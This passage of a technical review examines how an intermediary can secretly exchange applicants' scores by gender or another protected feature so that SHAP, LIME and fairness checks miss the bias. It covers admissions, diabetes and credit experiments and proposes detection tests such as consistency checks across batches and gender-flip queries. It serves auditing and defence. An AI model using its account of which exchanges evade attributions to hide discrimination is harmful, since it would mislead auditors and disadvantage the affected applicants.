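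Averaging these attributions can hide the exchange from an auditor again. The total of the scores is unchanged, so the gains and losses cancel, and the average gender attribution over all four people is 0. Averaging the absolute values instead gives 0.1. Averaging within each gender also gives values of size 0.1, and their signs show who gained.

Efficiency alone does not guarantee that gender receives the whole difference. Suppose the auditor uses the first woman's received score for the full coalition, but every smaller coalition keeps its original value. The missing 0.1 then appears only when the last feature joins. Each feature is equally likely to be last, so the Shapley formula divides the loss equally among them. With two features, gender receives −0.05, and with twenty it receives −0.005. This follows from the formula, though Yuan and Dasgupta don't discuss it. The exchange could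 therefore be much harder to see in a model with many features.

If the auditor submits the first woman alone, her score returns to 0.9, and gender can receive an attribution of exactly 0. But the attributions then explain a score she did not get.

Even when gender does receive the whole difference, the attribution may look harmless. Yuan and Dasgupta note that its average size cannot exceed the largest change in anyone's score. Suppose 1,000 people have scores evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Exchanging the scores of two neighbours changes each score by only about 0.001, and gender's attribution is no larger. But if the cut-off falls between those two people, the exchange determines which of them is accepted.

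### What happens when the software mixes coalitions

Yuan and Dasgupta found that SHAP software sometimes gave the protected feature a nonzero attribution. They attribute this to the software's use of estimates instead of an exact calculation. A more specific possible explanation is the way the software groups its inputs, but this is an inference that their experiments did not test.

According to the SHAP library's documentation, the model receives a table of inputs in one call, and the software then averages the outputs. The proof requires each exchange to stay within one coalition's mixtures. If a batch contains mixtures from several coalitions, an exchange can move a high score from one coalition to another. This doesn't change the batch's average, but it can change the average for each coalition involved.

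To see how this works, suppose an auditor explains the first woman's score by comparing her with the first man. There are four coalitions, each with one input:

| Known features | What the model scores | Score if submitted alone | Score in one mixed batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The man | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gender | A woman with his qualifications | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qualifications | A man with her qualifications | 0.9 | 0.9 |
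| Gender and qualifications | The woman | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the auditor submits the inputs one at a time, no two inputs can exchange scores within a call, so gender receives 0 and the qualifications receive 0.1. Suppose instead that the real woman is directly above the real man in the mixed batch, so these two exchange scores and the other two inputs keep theirs. The batch average is 0.85 with or without the exchange. But gender now lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.8 whether it joins first or second, so it receives −0.1.

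The attributions from the mixed batch add up to −0.1, which is the difference between the scores the woman and the man actually received. The division between the features is still questionable, because the woman's better qualifications now receive no credit.

The result also depends on how the program orders inputs with equal scores. In another order, the rule might only exchange 0.9 for 0.9 and 0.8 for 0.8, and gender would again receive 0. An auditor could therefore get different explanations from the same model and people.

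Batches may also be incomplete. To save time, one of SHAP's tools is designed not to re-evaluate a background example whose inputs have not changed. A batch can therefore contain only some of a coalition's mixtures, so the group in which the exchange happens again differs from the group that the software averages.

Yuan and Dasgupta acknowledge that their rule takes advantage of batches. If an explanation method submitted inputs one by one, the intermediary would have to keep track of earlier inputs and answers to do the same.

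### Admissions: mild exchanges and obvious ones

Yuan and Dasgupta ran their first experiment on 500 graduate admission records. The original score weighted GRE results, TOEFL results and a university rating equally. Research experience served as the protected feature. The original score ignored it, but the exchanges favoured students who had it. They compared LIME, linear SHAP and the SHAP library's default method, averaging the sizes of the attributions over 100 students.

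For the mildest neighbouring exchanges, SHAP and LIME gave research experience an attribution close to zero, while linear SHAP gave it a clearly nonzero one. As the exchanges distorted the list more, all three methods attributed more to research experience, and LIME's attribution rose the most. The three methods gave similar attributions to the other features, so the comparison is reasonably fair even though LIME's coefficients are not Shapley values.

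Two estimators are not enough to support Yuan and Dasgupta's general conclusion that a more accurate Shapley algorithm is more vulnerable to neighbouring exchanges. It also isn't clear that linear SHAP was less accurate here, since its figure follows from the difference between the scores students received and the scores the model had given them. The more practical problem is that linear SHAP needs the original model's weights. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read the scores doesn't have those weights, and would have been left with the two methods that found almost nothing.

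One setting was meant to mix students at random. LIME attributed almost nothing to research experience, while SHAP and linear SHAP attributed a substantial amount to it. Yuan and Dasgupta take this as a sign that LIME remains stable when the scores are merely noisy. But the rule they describe either favoured students with research experience or kept the original order, so these students still gained an advantage. LIME may have missed a real effect that the other two methods detected.

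The results for "SHAP" may not carry over to every audit that uses the library. By default, the library chooses an algorithm to suit the model and the data, and different algorithms can group the inputs differently. Yuan and Dasgupta expect other versions to give the protected feature somewhat higher or lower attributions. They leave several improved estimators, including a newer form of KernelSHAP, to future work.

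### Diabetes: two thresholds

The second experiment used 520 patient records. Yuan and Dasgupta trained a logistic regression to predict diabetes without using sex or age, and kept 20% of the records (about 104 people) for the audit. They then exchanged scores by sex alone or by both sex and age, treating the upper and lower halves of the list differently.

They imagined an auditor with two rules. The first rejects a model if a protected feature ranks among the ten most important or has an attribution above 0.05. The second rejects it if a measure of fairness between men and women has worsened by more than 0.5. The measures included the differences between the two groups' rates of positive predictions and between their error rates.

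In the table, "complete separation" means the whole favoured group ranks above the other group, and "partial advantage" means its members are only more likely to receive the better scores.

| Upper half of the list | Lower half of the list | Caught by |
|---|---|---|
| Complete separation | Partial advantage | Attribution threshold |
| Partial advantage | Neighbouring exchanges | Fairness threshold |
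| Complete separation | Neighbouring exchanges | Neither |
| Complete separation | No exchanges | Neither |
| Partial advantage | No exchanges | Neither |

Each rule caught one case that the other missed, so an auditor has good reason to use both kinds of check. Three cases passed both rules. The case that failed the fairness rule had one of the smallest attributions for sex, so a low attribution did not indicate that the groups' outcomes had stayed similar.

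The number of cases that passed depends heavily on the thresholds, which Yuan and Dasgupta chose for illustration. The fairness rule was very lenient, since its threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a change of 50 percentage points in the gap between men's and women's positive rates. A stricter auditor might have caught more of the cases, but with only about a hundred people, a strict rule would also flag chance differences.

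In another respect, the experiment made the auditor's task easier than usual. Yuan and Dasgupta measured how much fairness had worsened by comparing the altered scores with the original ones, which an auditor who deals only with the intermediary never sees. That auditor could still see a large gap between men and women, but would not know how much of it came from the model.

The attribution rule can also miss influence that is split between protected features. When the exchanges used age as well as sex, the attribution for sex fell and the one for age rose. Both attributions can therefore stay below the threshold even when the same influence would exceed it if attributed to one feature, so an auditor should also consider the features together.

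Khan and Khan (2026) returned to the same patient records with subtler exchanges in *The Unseen Hand*. They report SHAP values of effectively zero for the protected feature but leave defences to future work.

### Credit: exchanges at the top of the list

In their third experiment, Yuan and Dasgupta used the 1,000 loan applicants in the German Credit data. The original score depended only on the loan rate as a percentage of income, which SHAP correctly ranked first for every applicant. The researchers then separated the genders completely, first in the whole list and later only in part of it.

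| Rank of gender in the SHAP explanation | Whole list affected | Only the top 15% affected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67.1% of people | 1.7% of people |
| Second | 7.4% | 25.8% |
| Third | 13.4% | 13.7% |

An auditor would almost certainly have noticed the exchanges when they affected the whole list. When they affected only the top 15%, gender almost never ranked first. Yuan and Dasgupta wanted to match an earlier result by Slack and colleagues, whose manipulated models also pushed gender out of first place on this data set. Yuan and Dasgupta's method does not depend on recognising artificial inputs, so they expect it to keep working when the population changes.

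Restricted exchanges can still do harm. If the lender approves only the highest-scoring 15% of applicants, the affected part of the list contains everyone who gets a loan. Averaging over all applicants can hide the effect. If gender has an average attribution of 0.2 within the top 15% and 0 elsewhere, its average over the whole list is 0.03, low enough to pass the 0.05 threshold from the diabetes experiment. An auditor should therefore look separately at the people whose scores are high enough to affect the decision.

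A dishonest intermediary would have less success keeping gender out of second and third place than out of first. Gender was still among the top three features for 41.2% of people when only the top of the list was affected, and for 87.9% when the whole list was affected. An auditor who counted only how often gender came first would have missed this.

But these lower ranks are hard to interpret. Only the loan rate and gender could influence the altered scores, so whenever gender came third, a feature with no influence must have ranked at least as high. This could be a tie between attributions of zero or an error in the estimate. The ranks also depend on how many features the original score used. Because it used only one, even a very small attribution can put gender in second place, whereas in a credit model with twenty useful features the same attribution might put it near the bottom.

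## Detecting exchanges beyond neighbouring items

In the conclusion of their 2024 paper, Yuan and Dasgupta call detecting more complicated score exchanges an open problem. They write that they considered only exchanges between two nearby people in a ranked list, but two of their three kinds of exchange moved scores over long distances. One gave a group a partial advantage, and the other placed a group entirely above the other group. SHAP and LIME attributed more to the protected feature as the list became more distorted. Repeated exchanges between neighbours can also move a single woman from the top of a list of men to the bottom.

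Distance alone therefore doesn't hide an exchange. Auditors are more likely to miss rare long-distance exchanges, or mixtures of exchanges that favour different people. Yuan and Dasgupta suggest that SHAP might miss even the complete separation of two groups if it happened only once in 1,000 times. They did not test this and offer no robust detector for any of these cases.

### How distance changes the attributions

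If a model ignores gender, linear SHAP gives each person a gender attribution equal to the score they received minus the score the model gave them. Suppose a woman with 0.9 and a man with 0.5 exchange scores. Her attribution is −0.4 and his is +0.4. In a list of 1,000 people where nobody else's score changes, the mean absolute attribution is 0.8 / 1,000 = 0.0008. The auditor's threshold in the diabetes experiment was 0.05, more than 60 times as high.

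The table compares four patterns of exchange in a list of 500 women and 500 men, whose scores are evenly spaced between 0 and 1.

| Exchanges | Mean absolute attribution | Largest attribution | Women's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One across a gap of 0.4, favouring a man | 0.0008 | 0.4 | −0.0008 |
| 500 between neighbours, all favouring men | 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 62 across gaps of 0.4, all favouring men | 0.0496 | 0.4 | −0.0496 |
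| 62 across gaps of 0.4, half in each direction | 0.0496 | 0.4 | 0 |

The mean absolute attribution is almost the same for the first two patterns, although one woman loses 0.4 in the first and nobody loses more than about 0.001 in the second. With 62 wide exchanges, one person in eight has a very different score, but the mean is still just under the threshold.

By default, the SHAP library ranks features by this mean. The documentation for its *beeswarm plot* says that this puts less weight on rare but large effects, and shows how to rank features by their largest absolute value instead. The documentation for its *bar plot* shows how to summarise men and women separately, but the example averages absolute values within each group. In the first three patterns, this would give women and men bars of equal length, which would not show who gained. The auditor has to calculate the signed averages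 separately.

Signed averages are also less affected by estimation error. If the error in each person's attribution is random, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the mean absolute attribution is about 0.008 without any exchanges, and the 500 neighbouring exchanges barely change it. Most of the errors cancel in a signed average. For 500 women, the typical remaining error is about 0.00045, so an average of −0.001 begins to be distinguishable from zero. The difference between the women's and men's averages is about three times its typical error.

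The largest of 1,000 such errors would be about 0.03, so an attribution of 0.4 would be obvious. An auditor should therefore inspect the most extreme attributions to find rare, wide exchanges, and the signed group averages to find many small exchanges in the same direction. Neither check would detect small exchanges that favour women as often as men. These would not change the balance between the groups much, but a person just above a cut-off could still lose a place.

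Extreme values are useful only if the auditor computes explanations for everyone. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 people has only a 19% chance of including at least one of the two people in a single exchange. The calculation must also attribute the whole difference to gender. If it spreads a loss of 0.4 equally over twenty features, gender receives −0.02, which is smaller in magnitude than the largest errors.

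An auditor who has the original model's weights can avoid this problem without using Shapley values, by calculating the original scores and subtracting them from the received ones. Most auditors don't have the weights, so the more promising tests are meant to recover the original scores in other ways.

### Small exchanges made partly at random

Khan and Khan presented their study at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025 and posted it as a preprint in June 2026. They studied small, partly random exchanges between neighbours and between people a few ranks apart, which are meant to resemble natural variation. They report that after these exchanges, SHAP gave the protected feature, gender, an attribution of effectively zero.

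The evidence for this is narrow. The main text shows attributions for one model, a logistic regression on the diabetes data, and an appendix adds a neural network on the same data. Khan and Khan also used German Credit, but only to measure fairness. All the attributions come from SHAP's permutation-based algorithm, and other algorithms might give different results.

Khan and Khan also claim that the exchanges push fairness measures towards their ideal values. One such measure is the disparate impact ratio, whose ideal value is 1. It can exceed 1 here because the same group's rate is always divided by the other's. The ratio moved closer to 1 in every setting they report for the diabetes data and in all seven settings for a logistic regression on German Credit. For a neural network on German Credit, the ratio started at 0.90 and moved further from 1 in three of six settings, to 0.87, 0.84 and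 0.82. In the other three it rose slightly, to between 0.91 and 0.94. The test set contained only 200 applicants, so a single changed decision can shift the ratio by a hundredth or more.

Khan and Khan did not test a detector. They suggest that a vigilant auditor or a consistency check might catch the more obvious exchanges of Yuan and Dasgupta, but they didn't try a consistency check on their own exchanges. They call robust defences the most pressing next step. Their results show that an auditor should not rely on a small average attribution, but they don't show that other tests would fail as badly.

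### Scoring one person in different batches

A basic consistency check compares the score a person receives alone with the scores they receive in different batches. In the four-person university example, the women's original scores were 0.9 and 0.6, and the men's were 0.8 and 0.5. The intermediary swapped the two scores wherever a woman ranked directly above a man.

| People in the batch | First woman's score |
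|---|---|
| The first woman alone | 0.9 |
| Both women | 0.9 |
| The first woman and the first man | 0.8 |
| The first woman and the second man | 0.5 |
| All four | 0.8 |

A model that scores each person separately would give her 0.9 every time. Her lowest score comes from the batch with the second man. Nobody in that batch ranks between them, so they count as neighbours and exchange scores, even though their scores differ by 0.4. An auditor can therefore make exchanges between neighbours produce larger score changes by submitting small batches of people with very different scores.

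An intermediary that exchanged only similar scores would leave a batch unchanged if its scores were all far apart. To detect the exchanges, the auditor would need batches of people with similar scores, and would see only small differences. But if the model always gives the same output for the same input, a difference of 0.001 is as much a contradiction as one of 0.4. The check compares individual scores, so a large list doesn't weaken the result.

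Yuan and Dasgupta expect consistency checks to help but did not run any. They also point out that exchanges could go undetected where nobody expects consistent scores. A company that continually retrains its model may honestly give an applicant different scores on Monday and Tuesday. The auditor should submit the batches close together, or ask the company to keep one version of the model fixed during the audit.

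### Rankers that honestly depend on the batch

Some systems judge all the candidates together, so a person's score can legitimately depend on who else is in the list. In some, the score also depends on the order of the list, which is harder to justify. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) measured this effect in three language models that ranked films and books for users. Each model received the same candidates in 20 different orders. Repeating an identical input always produced the same ranking, so only the order could cause differences.

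The rankings were compared by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1. Nobody had tampered with these systems, yet with 25 candidates and no correction for the problem, the averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, so two rankings typically ordered 15% to 21% of the pairs differently.

One correction tested by Bito and colleagues evened out how often each input position led to a place in the top five, but it also made the rankings much less consistent, with a tau below 0.13. As with score exchanges, a balanced average was little evidence of how the system treated individual candidates.

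Changing the input order would be a poor test for exchanges. In the four-person example, the intermediary sorts the scores before swapping them, so the input order makes no difference unless scores are tied. The exchanged list would therefore get a perfect tau of 1. An auditor who relied on this test would miss the intermediary's manipulation and wrongly suspect the honest language models.

*One Pass, Any Order* (2026), by the same researchers, describes a ranker designed to give each candidate the same score in any input order, a property that standard decoder-only language models lack. Such a design would remove input order as an innocent explanation for inconsistent scores. It would not rule out an exchange, because the exchange rule doesn't depend on input order either. To detect an exchange, the auditor has to change which candidates are in the batch or what their records contain.

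### Changing only the recorded gender

If the auditor keeps the same people in a batch and changes only one person's recorded gender, any change in the scores must come from that field, as long as the system is otherwise stable. For example, the auditor could resubmit the four applicants with the first woman recorded as a man.

| | Original score | Received score | Received score after the change |
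|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| First man | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Second woman | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second man | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first woman gains 0.1, which shows that the recorded gender affects her score. The first man loses 0.1 even though his own record has not changed. If the model scored people separately, changing her recorded gender could not affect his score, even if the model used gender directly. His loss therefore points to an exchange. However, in a ranker that evaluates candidates together, changing one person's record can affect the others' scores without any manipulation.

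Testing every person in a list of 1,000 this way would take 1,000 extra batches and a million scores. A faster test uses one extra batch, with everyone recorded as a woman. The intermediary then has no men to favour, and if the model itself ignores gender, the four original scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 come back. Subtracting them from the received scores gives −0.1 for each woman and +0.1 for each man. For a list of 1,000, two calls would be enough to find the extremes and the signed group averages.

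The two calls also return the same set of numbers, assigned to different people. If scores are reported to many decimal places, this would be very unlikely in an honest system. It would be weaker evidence of manipulation if scores are rounded to one decimal place, and no evidence if the system returns ranks, because every ranking of four people contains the numbers 1 to 4. If the model uses gender, recording the men as women may also change their original scores. The auditor would then do better to score each person alone, with their true gender, and compare those scores with the ones from the full batch.

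These signs follow from the definition of a score exchange, but neither Yuan and Dasgupta nor Khan and Khan tested them. A negative result is weaker evidence, because an intermediary could base the exchange on something that correlates with gender rather than on the gender field itself. Yuan and Dasgupta give pregnancy status as an example and leave such cases to future work. Changing only the gender field would not affect such an exchange, and changing it for a pregnant applicant would create an unrealistic record, which the system might treat differently for reasons unrelated to manipulation. The test may also miss an exchange that happens only occasionally.

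### Rare exchanges and intermediaries with a memory

Suppose an exchange occurs in one call out of 1,000, independently of what happened in earlier calls. The chance of seeing at least one in *n* calls is 1 − 0.999^*n*. For this chance to reach 95%, the number of calls must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}994.2$$

If exchanges occur once in 1,000 calls, an auditor needs 2,995 calls for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. With 1,000 calls, the chance is only 63%. If exchanges occur once in 100 calls, 299 calls are enough for a 95% chance. If no exchange appears in 2,995 calls, the auditor can say that exchanges at a rate of one in 1,000 or more would probably have shown up, but not that exchanges never happen.

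This number is a minimum, because the auditor must also recognise an exchange. Each call needs people whose correct scores the auditor already knows, and whose scores and genders mean that an exchange would affect them.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong. If the exchanges affect only one small group of applicants, an auditor could repeat a batch without those applicants 3,000 times and never see an exchange. Testing different applicants is then more useful than repeating the same call. If a decision depends on a cut-off, an auditor with a limited number of calls should concentrate on applicants near it.

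An intermediary that stores earlier answers can defeat simple repetition. If it has stored the first woman's altered score of 0.8, it can return 0.8 whether the auditor submits her alone, with the second man or with all four, so the answers are consistent but wrong. It could also recognise her record with the gender changed and return 0.8 again.

Remembering earlier calls can help the intermediary less if the auditor asks for individual scores before anyone submits the full list, because the intermediary has to answer without knowing who will be in it. If it returns 0.9 for the first woman, it must later either keep that score or contradict it. In many audits, though, the live list comes first. The auditor can then submit new records that resemble the applicants without matching them, but a difference in scores would not prove manipulation, because the model itself may score similar people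 differently. A cryptographic proof that the developer's model produced each score would remove this uncertainty.

### Changing how the auditor calculates the explanation

Yuan and Dasgupta propose LIME as another way to detect exchanges. It does not average over complete coalitions, so their proof about Shapley values doesn't apply to it. In the admissions experiment, LIME responded more strongly than SHAP to heavy distortion but attributed almost nothing to the mildest neighbouring exchanges. It is therefore a reasonable second check for wide and frequent exchanges. It has not been tested on rare ones, and its average over all applicants would dilute their effect in the same way.

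Yuan and Dasgupta also suggest leaving some coalitions incomplete, so that an average no longer includes everyone whose score changed. In the four-person example, the second man gained 0.1, so leaving him out makes the average of the other three fall from 0.767 before the exchanges to 0.733 after. But in a list of 1,000 evenly spaced scores, when one of two exchanged neighbours is left out, the exchange changes the average by only about a millionth. They did not test the idea.

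In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of how much error leaving out coalitions can introduce. They measured how closely the attributions add up to the outcome they are supposed to explain, where 1 is perfect. In a ranking of 3,348 people in Alaska by predicted income, limiting coalitions to three of the ten features lowered this figure from 0.994 to 0.856 and raised the average error from about 20 places to about 480. An auditor could easily mistake such an error for manipulation, or overlook manipulation because of it.

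Yuan and Dasgupta also propose spreading out crowded scores before explaining them. If 1,000 applicants all score between 0.90 and 0.91, exchanging two neighbours' scores changes each by about 0.00001. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 makes the change about 100 times as large. This also exaggerates tiny differences between unmanipulated scores, and they acknowledge that it distorts the model's behaviour. They leave how useful the resulting explanations are to future work.

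Spreading scores out evenly can also make a wide exchange harder to detect. If only three people score between 0.5 and 0.9, an exchange between people with those two scores moves each of them only four places. If the list has 1,000 evenly spaced values, the difference between their scores shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.004. An auditor who uses this method should also keep the original scale.

### Explaining ranks instead of scores

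ShaRP, the method of Pliatsika and colleagues, uses a person's rank as the outcome. For known features *S*, the value function is

$$v_{\text{rank}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{rank}(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The method builds mixtures as usual, puts each one in the list in place of the real applicant, and averages the ranks. A second version uses the probability of reaching the top *k* places:

$$v_k(S) = P\bigl[\text{rank}(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \le k\bigr]$$

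These outcomes are closer to the decisions that matter. Pliatsika and colleagues give the example of a college applicant whose score could rise without improving her rank. For exchanges, the reverse case matters more, where the scores barely change but the outcome does. When a cut-off falls between two neighbours, exchanging their scores hardly changes either score, but one person's top-*k* outcome goes from 1 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 1. The attributions for each person therefore have to account for a whole unit.

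Averaging is a problem for ranks too. Four people always have an average rank of 2.5, and exactly *k* people are in the top *k*, whoever they are. The auditor still has to look at individuals or at each group separately. ShaRP helps by plotting contributions for each tenth of the ranked list. If a single exchange across a score gap of 0.4 in a list of 1,000 affects people in two tenths, the mean absolute change in score is 0.004 within each of those tenths, five times the mean for the whole list.

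A pairwise version explains one person's rank by comparing that person with another. It could show why the first man ranks above the first woman after the exchange, and an auditor could apply it to pairs of women and men with similar qualifications. If gender repeatedly accounted for the man's higher place, the auditor would have reason to check the scores, though a model that uses gender directly could produce the same pattern.

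Pliatsika and colleagues tried ShaRP on two rankers trained on job applications to a moving company. They used sex, race and weight-lifting ability as features and computed explanations for 100 people from a test set of 2,000. One ranker hardly relied on sex, but race raised some applicants by roughly 400 places. The other relied heavily on both. So ShaRP can reveal the influence of protected features in rankers that nobody has manipulated, but the researchers did not test it on exchanged scores.

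In such a test, ShaRP's software could calculate a rank that differs from the published one. It calculates ranks from the scores it receives, and it stores those scores to avoid querying the model again for the same input. This assumes that an input always has the same score. If the software first scored the first woman alone, it would keep using 0.9 and rank her first, although the university's list has her second. The auditor should compare the calculated rank with the published one, and switch off score storage when testing consistency.

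Explaining everyone this way can also be slow. An exact rank explanation for one person in the Alaska data took about 33 minutes, so explaining 1,000 people would take about 23 days on the same machine. The fastest approximation that kept the figure of 0.994 took 9.45 seconds per person, or less than three hours for 1,000 people, but it relied on stored answers.

### Fairness measures and the favourable outcome

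Fairness measures can reveal changes that don't appear in an attribution, as one did in Yuan and Dasgupta's diabetes experiment. Khan and Khan's results suggest that the choice of fairness measure matters as much as the threshold. The table compares the logistic regression on the diabetes data before any exchanges and in the setting that brought the ratio of positive predictions closest to 1.

| Measure | Before | After |
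|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the groups' rates of positive predictions | 2.40 | 0.99 |
| Difference in rates of positive predictions | 0.47 | −0.01 |
| Difference in true-positive rates | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Average difference in true- and false-positive rates | 0.03 | −0.26 |

The last two rows imply that the groups' false-positive rates were about 3 percentage points apart before the exchanges and about 39 points apart afterwards. An auditor who looked only at positive predictions would miss this gap and think the groups were treated almost equally. The test set contained only 104 patients, so these figures depend on few people, but a gap this large would deserve an explanation.

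To calculate error rates, the auditor needs to know which patients had diabetes. Lenders often lack the equivalent information, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A large gap in error rates also doesn't show what caused it. A company that openly adjusted its scores to equalise positive predictions could produce a similar table, and so could a poor model.

Yuan and Dasgupta also suggest that the developer and the user communicate directly about which outcome is favourable. An intermediary needs to know this to choose which way to exchange the scores, so withholding it might make an exchange harder. Yuan and Dasgupta don't explain how this would work or estimate its cost. For admissions or credit, the intermediary could usually guess which outcome is favourable.

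The information is more useful to the auditor, who needs it to interpret signed attributions. A negative attribution for women means a disadvantage if a high score leads to a loan, but an advantage if a high score leads to a refusal. For a diabetes prediction, the interpretation may depend on whether a positive result leads to treatment or to a higher insurance premium.

### Related detection methods since 2024

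No detector designed for score exchanges appears to have been published by October 2026. Newer defences with similar aims address other kinds of manipulation. SHLIME, Chauhan and colleagues' combination of LIME and SHAP, targets models that respond differently to artificial inputs than to real ones. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) addresses cases where someone alters a limited number of an input's features to change a classifier's prediction. It calculates a guaranteed minimum number of altered features that will appear among those the explanation ranks as most important. A score exchange leaves every applicant's features unchanged, so the method has no altered features to find.

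## What queries cannot establish, and what commitments and proofs add

An auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from a Shapley value even when nobody manipulates anything. Suppose an honest lender gives 60 points to every woman, 30 to low-income men and 70 to high-income men. The auditor explains a high-income woman's score using a background of four people, a woman and a man at each income level.

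| Known features | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Income | 65 |
| Gender | 60 |
| Income and gender | 60 |

Gender adds 5 points if it joins first and subtracts 5 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. But a man with her income would score 10 points more. The auditor could find this out with one extra query that changes only her recorded gender.

### Attributions and what-if questions

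Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that such failures affect every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is another name for efficiency. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

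The theorem concerns someone who wants to know how the model's output changes when one feature moves within a small range around a person's actual value. They must choose between two candidate answers, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises, using only the attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the feature varies continuously around the person's value and that some of the background data lie outside the small range. They also assume that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with a function made of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

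Under these assumptions, every rule for reading the attributions satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the probability of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of recognising the second, each taken for the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, so no rule beats guessing in the worst case.

An example with age as the only feature shows why. A 40-year-old applicant scores 50. Half the people in the background data are spread evenly between ages 35 and 45, and the rest are younger or older.

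| Scores from age 35 to 45 | Score at other ages | Background average | Age attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 throughout | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 50 throughout | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Rising from 45 to 55 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Rising from 45 to 55 | 30 | 40 | 10 |

By the efficiency property, the attribution is the applicant's score minus the background average. Half of that average comes from people whose ages are far from 40, so the attribution can take any value whether or not a slightly different age would change her score.

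A worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For a simple family of curved models with one feature, they proved that the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five tabular and three image, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular data sets, LIME and other methods that use only inputs close to the one being explained did much better.

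The theorem does not directly cover a gender column with two values. The researchers expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. The example at the start of this section shows only that the same kind of mistake is possible with two. The theorem also does not invalidate the calculation in which Laberge and colleagues' auditor divides the gap between men and women among the features. But the auditor would be wrong to read gender's share as a prediction of what would happen if one applicant's gender were different.

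What-if questions have a more direct answer, which is to query the model. Suppose that moving a feature by up to δ changes the output by at least ε somewhere, and that the output never changes faster than *L* per unit of the feature. The output must then differ from its original value over a stretch at least ε/*L* long. With *n* random queries in the range, the chance of finding a change is at least

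$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

If δ is 0.05, ε is 0.01 and *L* is 1, eleven queries have a 91% chance of showing a change. (Bilodeau and colleagues' formula has 2ε instead of ε, which holds if the change peaks well inside the range.) If the model ignores the feature, no query will show a change, so this test raises no false alarms. The test needs many more queries when features can matter in combination. For ten features together, the researchers estimate about 20,000.

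### When the company and the auditor want different things

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that explanations are of little use to an auditor. It distinguishes cooperative settings, such as a developer looking for faults, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may sue. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the exact model, so it can get a convenient result without saying anything false.

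In one of their examples, a linear regression and a random forest made the same prediction for 94% of cases in a diabetes data set, but the models' SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed. In another, which used breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. Each explanation may correctly describe its own model, but an outsider can't judge the model by whether its explanation looks sensible.

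Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner must be able to query the model to check an explanation. They argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the company's explanation and test the model directly for discrimination, using reference data the examiner chooses.

This argument is strong against relying on explanations that the company produces, but weaker against an auditor running SHAP independently. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation algorithms, but they care about who designs and runs the tests. A gap in approval rates doesn't show which features produce it. An auditor can use Shapley values to decide which features to investigate, then confirm any suspicion by changing individual records. Bordt and colleagues also regard explanations as useful for debugging and scientific discovery, where nobody gains from a misleading answer.

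### Surrogates that look fairer than the model

A company may explain a complicated model with a simple surrogate, such as a short decision tree. Researchers call it "fairwashing" when the surrogate is built to look fairer than the model it explains. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) examines when an auditor can detect fairwashing.

Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Two surrogates each reproduce 90% of its decisions.

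| | Lender | Honest surrogate | Misleading surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60 | 58 | 50 |
| Women approved | 40 | 42 | 50 |
| Gap | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Decisions that match the lender's | | 90% | 90% |

The honest surrogate makes mistakes at the same rate for both groups. It approves 90% of the people the lender approved and 10% of those it refused. Even so, it understates the gap by 4 points. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues proved that this happens whenever an imperfect surrogate makes such evenly spread mistakes. If *T* and *F* are the two rates (here 0.9 and 0.1), the understatement is

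$$\text{gap of the model} \times (1 + F - T) = 20 \times 0.2 = 4$$

An auditor therefore can't treat every understatement as deliberate, but can identify the misleading surrogate by the pattern of its mistakes. It refuses ten men whom the lender approved and approves ten women whom the lender refused. The FRAUD-Detect test calculates the rates of these mistakes separately for each group and flags the surrogate if the two groups' rates differ by more than a threshold. The auditor needs the records and decisions of people who have already been told their outcome, which makes it hard for the company to change those decisions afterwards.

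The researchers describe FRAUD-Detect as robust to a company that knows about it, but its robustness depends on the threshold. For one model of the COMPAS data with a gap of 0.214, a threshold of 0.2 let through a surrogate with no gap. With a threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that escaped detection had a gap of 0.107, so the company could still hide half the gap. The test also doesn't carry over directly to SHAP, because a Shapley explanation makes no decisions to compare with the company's.

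### Audits that expect manipulation

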